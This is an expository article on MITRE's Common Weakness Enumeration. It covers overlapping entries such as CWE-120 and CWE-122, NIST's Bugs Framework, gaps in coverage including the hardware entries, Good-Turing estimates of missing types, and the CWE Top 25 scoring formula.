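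Other overlaps arose when MITRE merged older lists. MITRE took CWE-120 from PLOVER, which called it "Unbounded Transfer", and CWE-122 from CLASP. Both entered CWE in the draft of 19 July 2006. CLASP and *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms* also had general entries for buffer overflow, which MITRE matched to CWE-120. NIST's *Toward a Periodic Table of Bugs* (2015), a set of slides critical of CWE, lists CWE-788, CWE-805 ("Buffer Access with Incorrect Length Value") and CWE-823 ("Use of Out-of-range Pointer Offset") among the neighbouring buffer entries, and calls CWE's many path traversal entries "too detailed".

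Vague wording causes overlap even when the entries are distinct. Some people use "buffer overflow" only for writing past the end of a buffer. Others include writing before the beginning, and some include reading outside the buffer. An early NIST poster, *The Bug Framework BF*, defines the term as access to any memory outside an array, which covers reads, while MITRE limits CWE-120 to writes. In CWE version 4.16, MITRE complained that people applied the term to integer overflows and format string bugs because attackers exploited them with similar techniques.

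*A Case Study on Software Vulnerability Coordination* (2020) accepts that some CWE entries are difficult to apply, but defends CWE by attributing much of the difficulty to vulnerabilities, such as buffer overflows, that chain many distinct weaknesses together. This explanation fits an integer overflow that leads to a buffer overflow, where the program contains two mistakes. It fits the surname program less well, because that program has one programming mistake and three correct labels.

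### Input validation and injection

CWE-20, "Improper Input Validation", overlaps with many other entries because a program that mishandles outside data could often have rejected the data first. In the view based on *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, MITRE lists CWE-120 as a child of CWE-20. The 2004 OWASP Top Ten, a list of security risks in web applications, had a similar overlap, since MITRE maps CWE-120 to both "Unvalidated Input" and "Buffer Overflows".

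Validation and injection are different problems. Validation checks whether the program should accept an input, while neutralisation stops accepted input from changing a command. The surname "O'Reilly" is valid input that can still break an SQL query. A shop that accepts an order for a negative number of lamps has a validation problem but no injection.

For the search form in the first section, CWE-89 is a better label than CWE-20 because a parameterised query would fix the program without rejecting any text. A rule against quotation marks would also have stopped the attack, but the lack of a possible defence is not necessarily the mistake that caused the weakness.

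One way to separate the two is to ask whether the program would still be unsafe if it accepted all valid input and nothing else. The search form would still be unsafe, because any text is a valid search. Ollama would be safe, so the missing check is the root cause in Ollama but not in the search form.

The surname program is harder to classify. If its specification limits surnames to 19 characters, the programmer has failed to enforce a rule about input, and CWE-1284, a child of CWE-20 that covers quantities such as lengths, may fit. If the specification allows longer names, the program should have made room for them. An outside analyst may not know which case applies.

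### Missing and incorrect access control

The Pillar CWE-284, "Improper Access Control", has three descendants that are more informative:

- *CWE-306, Missing Authentication for Critical Function*: the product never establishes who the user is.
- *CWE-862, Missing Authorization*: the product does not check whether the user may perform the action.
- *CWE-863, Incorrect Authorization*: the product checks, but does so wrongly.

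Suppose an online shop has a web address for deleting customer accounts. If anyone can use it without logging in, the weakness is CWE-306. If the shop requires a login but lets any customer delete any account, it is CWE-862. If only managers may delete accounts in their own branch, but the program checks only that the user is a manager, it is CWE-863. CWE-284 applies in all three cases, but the programmer can't tell from it whether to add a login, add a permission check or correct an existing one.

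The specific entries overlap too. A shop that requires no login usually cannot check a particular user's permissions, so both CWE-306 (missing authentication) and CWE-862 (missing authorization) describe it. CWE-306 is the better choice because the shop must know who the user is before it can decide what that user may do.

The line between "missing" and "incorrect" can depend on how much of the product an analyst considers. Suppose the shop shows the delete button only to managers but does not check again when it receives the delete request. The check is missing from the code that deletes the account, but the product as a whole has a check in the wrong place. Bishop and Bailey found the same problem with levels of description, and more specific entries do not remove it.

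### The Bugs Framework

Irena Bojanova of NIST has led the main alternative, the Bugs Framework, since 2014. *The Bugs Framework (BF)* (Bojanova, Black and colleagues, 2016) described three initial classes: buffer overflow, injection, and interaction frequency control, which concerns how often someone may do something. NIST (2024) published an overview of a much more formal system.

The framework describes each weakness as a cause, an operation and a consequence. Bojanova's *BF Vulnerability Specification Model* distinguishes two kinds of cause. A *bug* is an improper operation, due to a defect in the code or the specification. A *fault* is an improper operand, meaning that the operation receives something wrong to work on. The consequence is an *error*, which becomes the fault in the next weakness. The sequence ends with a final error that an attacker can exploit to cause a security failure.

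In these terms, the surname program contains roughly this sequence:

| Cause | Operation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Bug: the code for a length check is missing | Verify the length of the name | The program accepts a length too large for the buffer |
| Fault: the length is too large | Move a pointer along the buffer during the copy | The pointer goes past the end |
| Fault: the pointer is past the end | Write to memory | Buffer overflow, the final error |

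The failure might be a crash or the execution of an attacker's code. CWE-787 corresponds to the last row, CWE-122 adds a location to that row, and CWE-120 summarises the whole sequence. In the framework, both heap and stack overflows belong to the Memory Use class, which covers any object that a program initialises, reads, writes or clears improperly. An analyst can therefore record both the missing check and the bad write.

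Each class has its own operations, so in principle a weakness belongs in only one class. Bojanova (2024) claims in *Bugs Framework (BF)* that the taxonomies have "no gaps in coverage" and "no overlaps". Even if the classes do not overlap and each formal description has only one meaning, two analysts may reasonably describe the same flaw differently. The programmer could have rejected long surnames, or measured the name and reserved enough memory for it. An analyst who had the second repair in mind would begin the sequence with a faulty memory reservation instead of a missing check.

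The framework also needs more information than a CWE label does. The public record for Windows Media has enough detail to fill in little beyond the last row, so the analyst would have to leave the earlier rows blank or guess.

Its coverage is harder to judge. The models in Bojanova's 2024 slides cover input and output, data types and memory. They suit the surname program well, but the shop's missing permission check would need a different model. According to Inside Cybersecurity, NIST still planned eight more publications when the overview came out, including separate taxonomies for each type of class, the formal language and the tools. The claim of complete coverage is therefore safest if limited to the operations that NIST has already modelled.

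CWE remains far more widely used than the Bugs Framework (BF), even in NIST's own vulnerability database. Inside Cybersecurity reports that Bojanova has presented BF partly as a way to improve the CVE and CWE lists. In 2026 she was a member of the CWE working group behind CWE-1461. *NIST Bugs Framework (BF)* lists a pending patent application, which might make toolmakers cautious, since they can use CWE commercially for free, but there is no clear evidence that it has slowed adoption.

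For now, the framework looks better suited to studying vulnerabilities whose code is available than to labelling tens of thousands of short descriptions a year.

### MITRE's remedies

Steve Christey Coley, who assembled PLOVER as Steve Christey and is now CWE's technical lead, discussed some of these difficulties on 10 April 2025 at VulnCon, a conference on vulnerability management. His talk was titled *Hard Problems in CWE, and What it Tells us about Hard Problems in the Industry*. According to MITRE's *CWE Videos*, his topics included the hierarchy, conflicting terminology, the balance between quality and speed when MITRE changes the list, and how CWE's users have changed over the years. Having different kinds of users makes overlaps harder to remove, because an entry that looks redundant to a programmer may matter to someone who studies attacks.

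#### Deprecating and merging

MITRE can deprecate an entry, keeping its number on the list but telling people not to use it. To merge two entries, MITRE moves the content of one into the other and deprecates the empty one. CWE-247, which covered reliance on DNS lookups for security decisions, now only points readers to CWE-350.

MITRE rarely deprecates entries outside major reorganisations. According to MITRE, the number of deprecated entries of all kinds rose from 41 in version 3.0 to 61 in version 4.0, but only to 64 by version 4.10 in January 2023. MITRE deprecated no entries in versions 4.17 and 4.20, and three weaknesses in version 5.0.

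Merging works well for true duplicates, but it would be a poor solution for CWE-120 and CWE-122 because each records something the other leaves out. Deprecating an entry also does not correct existing vulnerability records, which keep the old number until someone changes them.

#### Rewriting entries and adding notes

MITRE has revised CWE-120 several times. In October 2008 it replaced the name "Unbounded Transfer" with one that mentions the missing size check. After version 4.16, it removed "leading to a buffer overflow" from the end of the description. It also changed the entry's parent from CWE-119, a broad Class for memory buffer errors, to the more specific CWE-787, though the parent is still CWE-119 in the simplified view, CWE-1003. The entry's full name still ends with "Classic Buffer Overflow", so a search for the vague term "buffer overflow" will find it.

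In its mapping notes, MITRE warns that people may choose CWE-120 just because it mentions a buffer overflow, and limits the entry to copies that write past the end of a buffer without a size check. It directs analysts to CWE-125 for reads and to CWE-131 for miscalculated sizes. This should help an analyst who reads the notes and knows what the code did. But the notes do not rule out CWE-122, which MITRE's *CWE-122* labels Allowed, so an analyst can follow the notes for both entries and still find that both fit.

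#### Recording the overlap

With CWE 5.0, MITRE can record an overlap without removing either entry. Unlike ChildOf, the new Overlaps relationship is symmetric, so if CWE-120 overlaps CWE-122, then CWE-122 also overlaps CWE-120. The relationship is not transitive. CWE-120 overlaps both the stack entry and the heap entry, but those two do not overlap each other, because a single buffer cannot be in both places. A program that followed every Overlaps link and merged the results would therefore combine weaknesses that do not overlap.

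MITRE describes Overlaps as a relationship for "the uncommon case", yet about a quarter of the vulnerabilities in Nong and colleagues' sample had two overlapping labels that were both acceptable. These statements are compatible, because a few overlapping pairs can affect many vulnerabilities if their entries are used often, and the quarter may include many pairs of parent and child entries.

An analyst can't tell from an Overlaps link which entry to choose. The recorded dimensions help somewhat, since they can show that CWE-120 concerns a behaviour and CWE-122 a resource, and that the labels are compatible. They help less with CWE-120 and CWE-787, because an unchecked copy and a bad write are both behaviours, and the dimensions don't show that the missing check came first. The Bugs Framework makes that order explicit.

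### When overlap affects the results

Overlapping entries can still be useful, which is one of Amoroso's criteria for a taxonomy, even though they fail his criterion of mutual exclusion. A programmer who looks up the surname flaw under any of its three entries will learn to control how much the program writes to the buffer, so for that purpose it hardly matters which entry the analyst chose.

Totals can also stay accurate despite overlap if all the likely labels belong to the same group. MITRE built the view CWE-1400, *Comprehensive Categorization for Software Assurance Trends*, partly for research into eliminating weaknesses through measures such as safer programming languages. CWE-120, CWE-122 and CWE-787 all belong to its Memory Safety grouping. A researcher estimating how many vulnerabilities a memory-safe language might prevent can therefore ignore which of the three an analyst chose.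 The choice would matter if some analysts had used CWE-20, which belongs to a different grouping.

Another solution is to count vulnerabilities instead of labels. *What Is Under the Hood?* (2026), a study of outside code used in construction software, assigns each vulnerability all the CWE entries in its advisories but counts it as one vulnerability. The shares for individual entries may then total more than 100%, which is a problem only if they are added together.

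Researchers who need exclusive classes can also build their own. *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' ability to repair weaknesses, uses ten, with separate classes for injection, input validation and memory safety. To check their coverage, it sorts all 956 weaknesses in CWE 5.0 into the ten classes or an out-of-scope group. A weakness takes the class of its nearest relative from the test when CWE-1000 gives a clear answer. The researchers placed the others by hand and found 26 too general for any one class. Each weakness therefore has at most one class, but another team might place the hand-sorted weaknesses differently.

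Overlap does more damage when someone compares entries. Suppose a company publishes 100 flaws like the one in the surname program every year, but labels them CWE-122 in the first year and CWE-120 in the second. Heap overflows will appear to have vanished, although the company's programmers are still making the same mistake.

The treatment of parents and children can change a count just as much. In the 2025 data, 219 records had the exact label CWE-269, "Improper Privilege Management", according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights*. Including all its children would have raised the figure to 633. *A Suite of Metrics for Calculating the Most Significant Security Relevant Software Flaw Types* (2020) reduces this problem by evaluating Classes separately from more specific entries. This would not help with CWE-120 and CWE-787, which are parent and child but both Bases.

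Overlapping entries can also distort comparisons between code scanners, which were one of the original reasons for CWE. If one tool reports CWE-120 and another reports CWE-122 for the same line, a customer who compares only the numbers will think that each tool found something the other missed. It is safer to match the findings by their location in the code first, then check whether the labels are compatible. MITRE's Overlaps links could automate that check if MITRE records enough of them.

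## Finding gaps and judging coverage

Analysts also meet flaws that no entry describes well. The list may have one of three faults, and each needs a different repair:

- *A missing domain*: the list leaves out a whole kind of product. CWE had no hardware section until 2020.
- *A missing entry*: the list covers the domain and has similar mistakes, but not this one.
- *A missing level*: one entry is too general to help and another is too narrow to fit, with nothing between them.

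A program might let a user choose where in a file to start reading and never check the number. Until June 2020, an analyst could have classified this flaw as CWE-20, "Improper Input Validation", but that entry also covers many other flaws. CWE-129, "Improper Validation of Array Index", describes the same mistake only for arrays. In version 4.1, MITRE added CWE-1285, which covers any index, position or offset, and placed CWE-129 below it. CWE-129 moved from Base to Variant, the only change of level in that release. CWE-1285 was one of six new children of CWE-20. Another, CWE-1287, describes the missing check in Ollama.

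A missing level is the easiest gap to find from vulnerability records, because many flaws end up mapped to the general entry. In September 2019 MITRE called CWE-20 "very broad" and said that more specific entries were desirable. Analysts who stop searching too early can also produce this pattern. In a podcast episode of May 2026, MITRE staff listed overly broad choices among the common mapping problems. Telling the two causes apart requires rereading a sample of the records and checking whether a suitable child entry already existed.

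A missing entry is harder to detect, because analysts may file the flaws under several neighbouring entries. Counting vulnerability records can't reveal a missing domain if nobody publishes records for that kind of product.

### How the list grew

| Date | Version | Weaknesses | New weaknesses in the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 3.4 | 808 | None |
| February 2020 | 4.0 | 839 | First hardware entries, about 30 |
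| June 2020 | 4.1 | 875 | 27 hardware, 8 software |
| August 2020 | 4.2 | 891 | 15 hardware, 1 software |
| December 2020 | 4.3 | 916 | 20 hardware, 6 software |
| January 2026 | 4.19.1 | 944 | None |
| October 2026 | 5.0 | 956 | 16, with 3 older ones deprecated |

These are the totals MITRE announced with each release, and they are occasionally off by one. For example, the additions and deprecations in version 5.0 should give a total of 957.

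The list gained 108 weaknesses between September 2019 and December 2020, but only 40 in the nearly six years after that. Most of the 108 were hardware weaknesses, including 62 of the 77 that MITRE added in versions 4.1 to 4.3. An *EE Times* article gives a figure of 30 for version 4.0, which is less certain because it counts everything in the new hardware view, and some of those entries may not have been new. In version 4.19, that view also held older software entries, such as CWE-276, "Incorrect Default Permissions". If all 30 were new, hardware contributed 92 of the 108, or 85%.

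An earlier jump had a similar cause. The list grew from 714 weaknesses in November 2017 to 806 in January 2019, when MITRE added 89 entries on quality problems that make vulnerabilities easier to introduce or harder to detect. Both jumps followed decisions to widen the list's scope, so its growth is a poor measure of how quickly people discover new kinds of mistake. The slow growth since 2020 could mean that the list is close to complete within its existing domains, or that MITRE and its volunteers only have time to write a few entries a year.

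### Hardware as a late domain

CWE was late to cover some domains. MITRE added content for mobile applications in 2014. In October 2019, it announced that it would explore adding hardware, a much larger omission, and named Rowhammer, Meltdown and Spectre among its reasons.

Rowhammer and Spectre attacks can succeed even if the victim's program contains no mistakes. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of memory cells so often that electrical interference changes bits in a neighbouring row, which may belong to another program. Spectre exploits processors that save time by predicting which instructions they will need and running them in advance. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory, and an attacker can use them to work out secret data.

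Even before CWE had hardware entries, an analyst could, with some effort, have classified Spectre under CWE-1037, which describes processor optimisations that remove or modify security-critical code. That entry is useful to a programmer whose security check the processor has bypassed, but less useful to an engineer designing the next processor. Rowhammer was harder to classify until version 4.1, when MITRE added CWE-1256, "Hardware Features Enable Physical Attacks from Software".

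Other entries from that release show how little the software list had to do with chip design. One covers devices whose firmware nobody can update. Another covers the failure to handle bits that flip by chance, for instance when a stray particle strikes a chip, and a third covers chips that an outsider can copy or analyse by photographing their circuits.

The file format also covered hardware poorly. For version 4.0, MITRE had to add Verilog and VHDL, which engineers use to describe circuits, to the programming languages an entry could name. It also added hardware designers to the list of possible readers and rebuilt its list of technologies. A missing domain can therefore be hard to add one entry at a time, because the format's fields reflect the products the editors had in mind.

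MITRE also built the hardware section in a different order from PLOVER, which Christey had started by collecting real vulnerabilities and then grouping them. In January 2020 MITRE published thirteen planned headings, such as "Memory and Storage Issues", and invited people to suggest weaknesses for them. This was probably unavoidable, because public records of hardware flaws were scarce and often vague, but headings chosen in advance can steer contributors towards problems that fit them. A hardware special interest group, with more than 40 representatives from chip makers, tool companies and other organisations, began work that November, after most of the year's entries were out.

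### From a gap to an entry

Anyone can propose a weakness. MITRE's *Contribute Weakness Content to CWE* requires contact details, a description of the submission, related weaknesses and references. Naming related weaknesses makes the submitter look at the nearest existing entries, which should catch some duplicates. The proposal joins MITRE's queue and later appears in the Content Development Repository, an online workspace where others can comment. MITRE opened the repository to the public in April 2025. Before then, people had to ask for access.

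CWE-1431 began with a flaw that its finders could not classify. Andy Meza and Jason Oberg were involved in a security analysis of OpenTitan, an open-source design for a chip that the rest of a device relies on for security. The Kastner Research Group's *Putting a Name to a Face* reports that the analysis, which used a tool that tracks where information flows through a circuit, found a weakness in an encryption component. CWE-1431 describes a component that sends intermediate results of encryption to its outputs. These can be dangerous because they may reveal more about the key than the final result does.

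The researchers considered this a common weakness, but CWE had no entry for it, so they submitted a proposal and worked with MITRE on the text. MITRE published the entry in April 2025, so CWE evidently still had gaps in its hardware coverage five years after it began covering hardware. The case also shows that the gaps people find depend on the tools they use. Someone testing OpenTitan only for wrong answers could have missed this weakness, because the encryption may still produce the right final result.

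#### CWE-1461

CWE-1461, "Hardware Simulation/Synthesis Mismatch", took a larger group to write. An engineer describes a circuit in a language such as Verilog and tests the description in a simulator. A synthesis tool then turns the description into a network of logic gates, which can behave differently from the simulation.

Suppose a design has a memory with eight items, numbered 0 to 7, but receives a four-bit address that can go up to 15. Another component requests item 12. The simulator may return X, meaning an undefined value. The finished circuit has to return a real value, and if it ignores the highest bit of the address, binary 1100 becomes 100 and the circuit returns item 4. If item 4 is a secret key, the circuit has leaked it, even though the key never appeared in simulation.

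The hardware group was discussing this problem by mid-2025. Monroe (2025), in *June 13th HW CWE meeting agenda*, quotes a message from Parbati Manna of Intel, the group's co-chair, about Oberg's presentation on memory errors in hardware. Manna explained that a read outside the permitted range might return an undefined value in simulation but real data from an unintended place in the circuit. Manna also asked members to consider whether MITRE should update existing entries or create new ones.

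There was a case for updating CWE-125, "Out-of-bounds Read", which already describes the request for item 12. A note about hardware could have explained the unusual result. But a new entry can also cover cases where the simulation and the circuit may differ even though no address is out of range. Checking the address would prevent this leak, but the new entry directs the engineer to test the synthesised design, which could reveal other mismatches too.

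MITRE eventually published a separate entry in version 5.0. MITRE describes the starting point only as an "identified coverage gap" and does not say whether the 2025 discussion led to the entry, though Manna belonged to the working group that revised it. The group's 26 members came from chip makers such as Intel and NXP, design-tool companies such as Synopsys and Siemens, several universities, NIST and MITRE. They revised the entry's scope, examples, advice and relationship to existing weaknesses. An AI system helped draft parts of the material, which the experts reviewed and edited.

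That is a lot of work for one of sixteen new weaknesses. It should produce a better entry than a submission form could, but a list that relies on such groups will always lag behind the flaws engineers are seeing. Groups organised by domain may also miss problems that span several domains. In September 2026 MITRE announced a Cross-Domain Special Interest Group to bring together its separate efforts on software, hardware, AI and other areas.

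#### Research Gap notes

MITRE can use a Research Gap note in an entry to record where published knowledge is thin, even before anyone is ready to fill the gap. When MITRE added the six children of CWE-20 in version 4.1, it also revised CWE-20's Research Gap note, the only such note it changed in that release.

Such notes go out of date. A remark that researchers have neglected a problem may have been correct in 2006 and wrong ten years later, and readers could not always tell when MITRE wrote it. Since version 5.0, MITRE has been able to attach a CWE version and release date to each note. Someone could also use these dates to list old notes and check which gaps are still open, though the notes cover only gaps that somebody has noticed.

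### Entries without vulnerabilities

By contrast, nearly two in five CWE weaknesses had no vulnerability mapped to them in the 2025 Top 25 dataset, in a year with 39,080 records. MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights* (2026) counts 571 weaknesses in the dataset, and the full list had about 944 at the time, which leaves about 370 unmapped. MITRE does not explain why, but there are several likely reasons.

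MITRE discourages analysts from using about a hundred of the weaknesses to classify vulnerabilities, mostly because they are too general. Analysts are also unlikely to choose the 89 entries for quality problems, because these problems lead to vulnerabilities only indirectly.

Other weaknesses may have occurred but been recorded under different labels. A public description may mention path traversal without giving the exact sequence of dots and slashes, so the analyst cannot choose among the detailed variants inherited from PLOVER. NVD analysts normally use the simplified view, which leaves out most of the list. Vague descriptions affect hardware entries too. Intel's *Raising Awareness of Hardware Security Weaknesses* reports that many CVE Records use the wrong CWE entry or do not clearly give the root cause, and that descriptions often rely on generic terms such as "access control".

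A weakness may also be common but seldom published. Engineers can correct a mistake in a chip design before anyone manufactures the chip, and a company that finds a flaw in its own internal software has no reason to request a CVE number. Finally, a weakness may have become rare because the technology it affects has become rare. For example, CWE-623 covers unsafe ActiveX controls, components that web pages could run in old versions of Internet Explorer.

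These explanations call for different responses. If analysts are overlooking an entry, MITRE could give it a clearer name or merge it with a similar entry. If engineers usually catch the weakness before release, the entry may be serving its purpose. Deleting everything that went unused for one year would remove both kinds of entry. A better test would be to sample records with general labels, read the code and patches, and count how many belong under unused entries. Companies' internal bug databases would provide another check, if the companies were willing to share totals.

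### Estimating what is missing

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of real cases that analysts cannot classify. Suppose they examine 500 randomly chosen vulnerabilities with this result:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| A Base or Variant fits | 400 |
| Only a Class or Pillar fits | 60 |
| No entry fits | 15 |
| The record has too little information | 25 |

The last 25 cases should be left out because they reflect the records rather than the list. Of the other 475, 15 (3.2%) fit no entry. If a fitting entry must also be specific enough to suggest a repair, the number without one rises to 75 (15.8%). Anyone who reports only one of these figures should state which definition of "fit" it uses.

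The NVD's placeholder labels can't replace this measure, because "Other" means only that nothing in the simplified view fits. Analysts must also be able to leave a case unclassified, because forcing them to pick a category would hide the gap.

#### The Good-Turing estimate

A different method estimates how often cases will turn up that are unlike any in the sample. I. J. Good (1953) published it in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, and credited Alan Turing with the basic idea. Good was thinking of samples of animals. A naturalist who has caught 500 butterflies wants to know the chance that the next one belongs to a species not yet caught. The estimate needs only the number of species caught exactly once, *f*₁, and the total number of butterflies, *n*:

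```
chance that the next case is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n
```

If analysts sort 500 vulnerabilities by the underlying mistake and 20 of the types contain only one case each, the estimated chance that the next vulnerability will be of a type they have not seen is 20 / 500, or 4%.

This works because any of the 500 cases in the sample can be treated as if it had arrived after the other 499. It would look new only if none of them had the same type. That is true of 20 cases, so a case chosen at random would look new 4% of the time.

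The algebra gives nearly the same result. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of all vulnerabilities that belong to type *i*. The next case reveals this type for the first time if none of the first *n* cases belonged to it and the next one does. Adding up the probabilities for all types gives the first line below. The second line gives the average value of the estimate over many samples:

```
true chance of a new type:   Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ
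average value of f₁ / n:     Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹
```

The two expressions differ only by a factor of (1 − *p*ᵢ), which is almost 1 for a rare type. Both are close to zero for common types, so those types hardly matter.

The estimate is rough in a sample of this size. Chance alone could easily have produced 11 or 29 single-case types instead of 20, so the true figure might be anywhere from about 2% to 6%. It also doesn't give the number of missing types. A 4% chance could come from 40 missing types that each account for 0.1% of vulnerabilities, or from 4,000 that each account for 0.001%.

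The Good-Turing estimate also measures something different from the share of unclassified cases, because a type can be new to the sample and already have a CWE entry. The estimate applies directly to a list built from the sample itself, such as Christey's PLOVER, with 290 types and roughly 1,500 vulnerabilities. Even there it would mislead, because MITRE describes the examples as diverse. If Christey looked for unusual cases, PLOVER would have more single-case types than a random sample.

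In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme applied the estimate to software testing with fuzzers, programs that feed other software large numbers of generated inputs. Each input is a case, and each path it takes through the software can serve as a type. If, after a million inputs, 50 paths have been reached exactly once, the chance that the next input reaches a new path is about 0.005%. A tester can use this to decide whether to keep running the fuzzer.

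#### When the estimate fails

Good's reasoning assumes that the cases are independent and that the next one comes from the same population as the earlier ones. A simple fuzzer nearly meets these assumptions because it can keep generating inputs in the same way. Vulnerability records do not, because one researcher may look for the same mistake in a hundred products and publish a hundred records. This adds at most one new type, so it lowers the estimate.

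New technology causes a larger error. In 2015 an analyst could have taken a perfect random sample of software vulnerabilities and found almost no types with only one case. The estimate would have been close to zero, and correct for software of that period. But the analyst could not have used it to anticipate Spectre, because the sample contained no information about flaws in processor design.

Attackers and researchers also change where they look. When programmers remove an easy weakness, attackers have more reason to try another, and when someone publishes a new kind of flaw, others search for similar ones. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found a comparable problem with fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs. Such a fuzzer becomes more likely to reach some errors as it runs, and the ordinary estimates substantially understated the remaining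 risk.

The result also depends on how finely the analysts divide the types. If they merged the 20 single-case types into ten broader types with two cases each, *f*₁ would fall to zero, and the estimated chance of a new type would drop from 4% to zero, even though the vulnerabilities were the same.

### Broad parents and claims of completeness

Entries broad enough to cover any weakness can make a list look complete. CWE's ten Pillars are nearly that broad. When Spectre became public, an analyst could have put it under CWE-693, "Protection Mechanism Failure", and reported that the list had no gap.

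The hardware entries show that coverage by a broad category is not evidence that the list would help anyone foresee a flaw. When MITRE added 27 of them in version 4.1, it fitted them into the existing hierarchy without a new Pillar, so in a formal sense the old Pillars had already covered hardware. But nobody could have worked out from "Protection Mechanism Failure" that a chip might start using its security settings before it had given them known values, which is the subject of CWE-1271. An engineer needs the specific entry to know what to test. Broad parents are still useful for arranging entries and for holding a new flaw until someone studies it.

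A taxonomy with an "everything else" class is exhaustive by construction, which limits what Amoroso's criterion of exhaustiveness can establish. A claim about coverage can be tested if it specifies the kind of product, the period, the source of the cases and the level of detail. One such claim would be that a CWE entry at the Base or Variant level fits 84% of the well-documented vulnerabilities published in server software in 2025.

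A harder test would be to classify flaws discovered since December 2020 using CWE version 4.3, released that month, and count those for which it has no specific entry. The OpenTitan weakness would be counted. Repeating the test with several old versions would show how quickly the list falls behind, and in which domains. The test would still miss flaws that nobody has reported, and results from the past few years may be a poor guide if the technology is changing quickly.

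## How the CWE Top 25 ranks weaknesses

Software makers can use the CWE Top 25, MITRE's yearly ranking of software weaknesses, to decide which to work on first. A weakness can rank only if it has a CWE entry and analysts have assigned that entry to enough vulnerabilities, so the ranking depends on how MITRE divides weaknesses into entries and how analysts assign them.

### The formula

The score multiplies how often a weakness occurs by how severe its vulnerabilities are. In plain notation, the formula that MITRE used for 2025 is:

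```
frequency = (count − lowest count) / (highest count − lowest count)
severity  = (mean CVSS − lowest CVSS) / (highest CVSS − lowest CVSS)
score     = frequency × severity × 100
```

The count is the number of vulnerabilities mapped to the entry, and the mean CVSS is their average severity score. The subtractions and divisions put both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose that counts run from 1 to 7,001 and CVSS scores from 2 to 10. Three weaknesses would then score as follows:

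| Weakness | Count | Mean CVSS | Frequency | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,001 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| B | 1,401 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.875 | 17.5 |
| C | 71 | 9.6 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The vulnerabilities under C are the most severe on average, but C scores less than 1 because there are so few of them. Severity cannot exceed 1, so a weakness with a fifth as many cases as the most common one can score at most about 20, even if every case has a CVSS score of 10.

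Multiplying a count by an average gives a total, so an entry's score is very nearly proportional to the combined severity of its vulnerabilities, where severity is the CVSS score minus the lowest CVSS score in the data. If the lowest score is 2, a hundred vulnerabilities scored 6 contribute as much as fifty scored 10, because 100 × 4 and 50 × 8 are both 400.

MITRE counts a vulnerability only if it has a CWE entry and a CVSS 3.0 or 3.1 severity score, since other versions of CVSS calculate the score differently. A vulnerability with two CWE entries counts once toward each.

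### What happens when MITRE splits an entry

If MITRE replaced A with two narrower entries of 3,501 and 3,500 cases, both with a mean CVSS of 6, the highest count would fall to 3,501. B's frequency would double to 0.4 and its score would rise to 35, although nothing about B had changed. The two new entries would score about 50 each, so B would drop from second place to third. If MITRE instead divided A into three equal parts, B would score 52.5 and take first place.

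Splitting a less common entry, such as B, would not change the highest count of 7,001. If MITRE divided B into entries with 701 and 700 cases, they would score 8.75 and 8.74. These add up to almost exactly B's old score, but either entry might score too low for the Top 25.

Conversely, adding the scores of several related entries gives a fair estimate of what they would score as one entry, if the merged entry would not be the most common on the list and few vulnerabilities carry more than one of the labels.

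The same changes can occur even when the CWE list stays the same, because MITRE decides whether to count a vulnerability under the entry the analyst chose or under a more general one. It changed this rule in 2025.

### From expert judgement to data

The first Top 25, in 2009, reflected a consensus of vulnerability researchers, according to an email to a CWE mailing list by Joe Jarzombek (2025), who represented the US Department of Homeland Security when it began sponsoring CWE. The list had no scoring system, and the researchers arranged the weaknesses in three broad groups, one of which was "Insecure Interaction Between Components".

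MITRE relied on expert judgement for its lists until 2011 and introduced the formula in 2019. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* (2026) treats this move to data as one of the main developments in CWE's history. MITRE's *Supplemental Details* (2022), which explains the 2022 ranking, says the advantages are that public records are more objective than surveys and opinions and that other people can repeat the calculation.

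The second advantage is limited. The NVD keeps changing old records, does not always adopt MITRE's corrections, and could not record chains when MITRE wrote the explanation, so someone who repeats the calculation a few months later may get a different list. Experts also have an advantage over the formula because they can include a serious weakness that seldom appears in public records.

Five of the 2009 entries are on the 2025 list: input validation, operating system command injection, cross-site scripting, SQL injection and cross-site request forgery. All five came from the 2009 list's group on insecure interaction. The other twenty may have dropped off for several reasons, since both software and the CWE list changed a great deal in sixteen years.

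CWE-119, the Class for memory buffer errors, ranked first in the 2019 list with a score of 75.56. Cross-site scripting was second with 45.69, followed by CWE-20 ("Improper Input Validation") with 43.61 and CWE-200 ("Information Exposure") with 32.12. MITRE now discourages analysts from using three of these four entries. The early data-driven lists were therefore fairly good at showing which labels analysts used, but less useful to a programmer deciding what to fix.

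MITRE's staff corrected some mappings by hand, then converted all the mappings to the simplified view, CWE-1003. For instance, a heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122) became an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787). MITRE dropped any mapping that had no counterpart in the view.

### The 2025 list

For 2025, MITRE stopped this conversion and removed one large CNA's duplicate parent mappings, which would have pushed broad entries up the list. MITRE does not mention a similar clean-up for other CNAs, and some double counting probably remains.

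MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) gives the ranks, and the Japanese technology site @IT, in *「認可の欠落」が4位に急浮上 「最も危険な脆弱性Top 25」MITREが公開* (2026), gives the scores. These are the top ten and the four entries that had no rank the year before:

| Rank | Weakness | Score | Rank in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CWE-79, Cross-site Scripting | 60.38 | 1 |
| 2 | CWE-89, SQL Injection | 28.72 | 3 |
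| 3 | CWE-352, Cross-Site Request Forgery | 13.64 | 4 |
| 4 | CWE-862, Missing Authorization | 13.28 | 9 |
| 5 | CWE-787, Out-of-bounds Write | 12.68 | 2 |
| 6 | CWE-22, Path Traversal | 8.99 | 5 |
| 7 | CWE-416, Use After Free (using memory that the program has already released) | 8.47 | 8 |
| 8 | CWE-125, Out-of-bounds Read | 7.88 | 6 |
| 9 | CWE-78, OS Command Injection | 7.85 | 7 |
| 10 | CWE-94, Code Injection | 7.57 | 11 |
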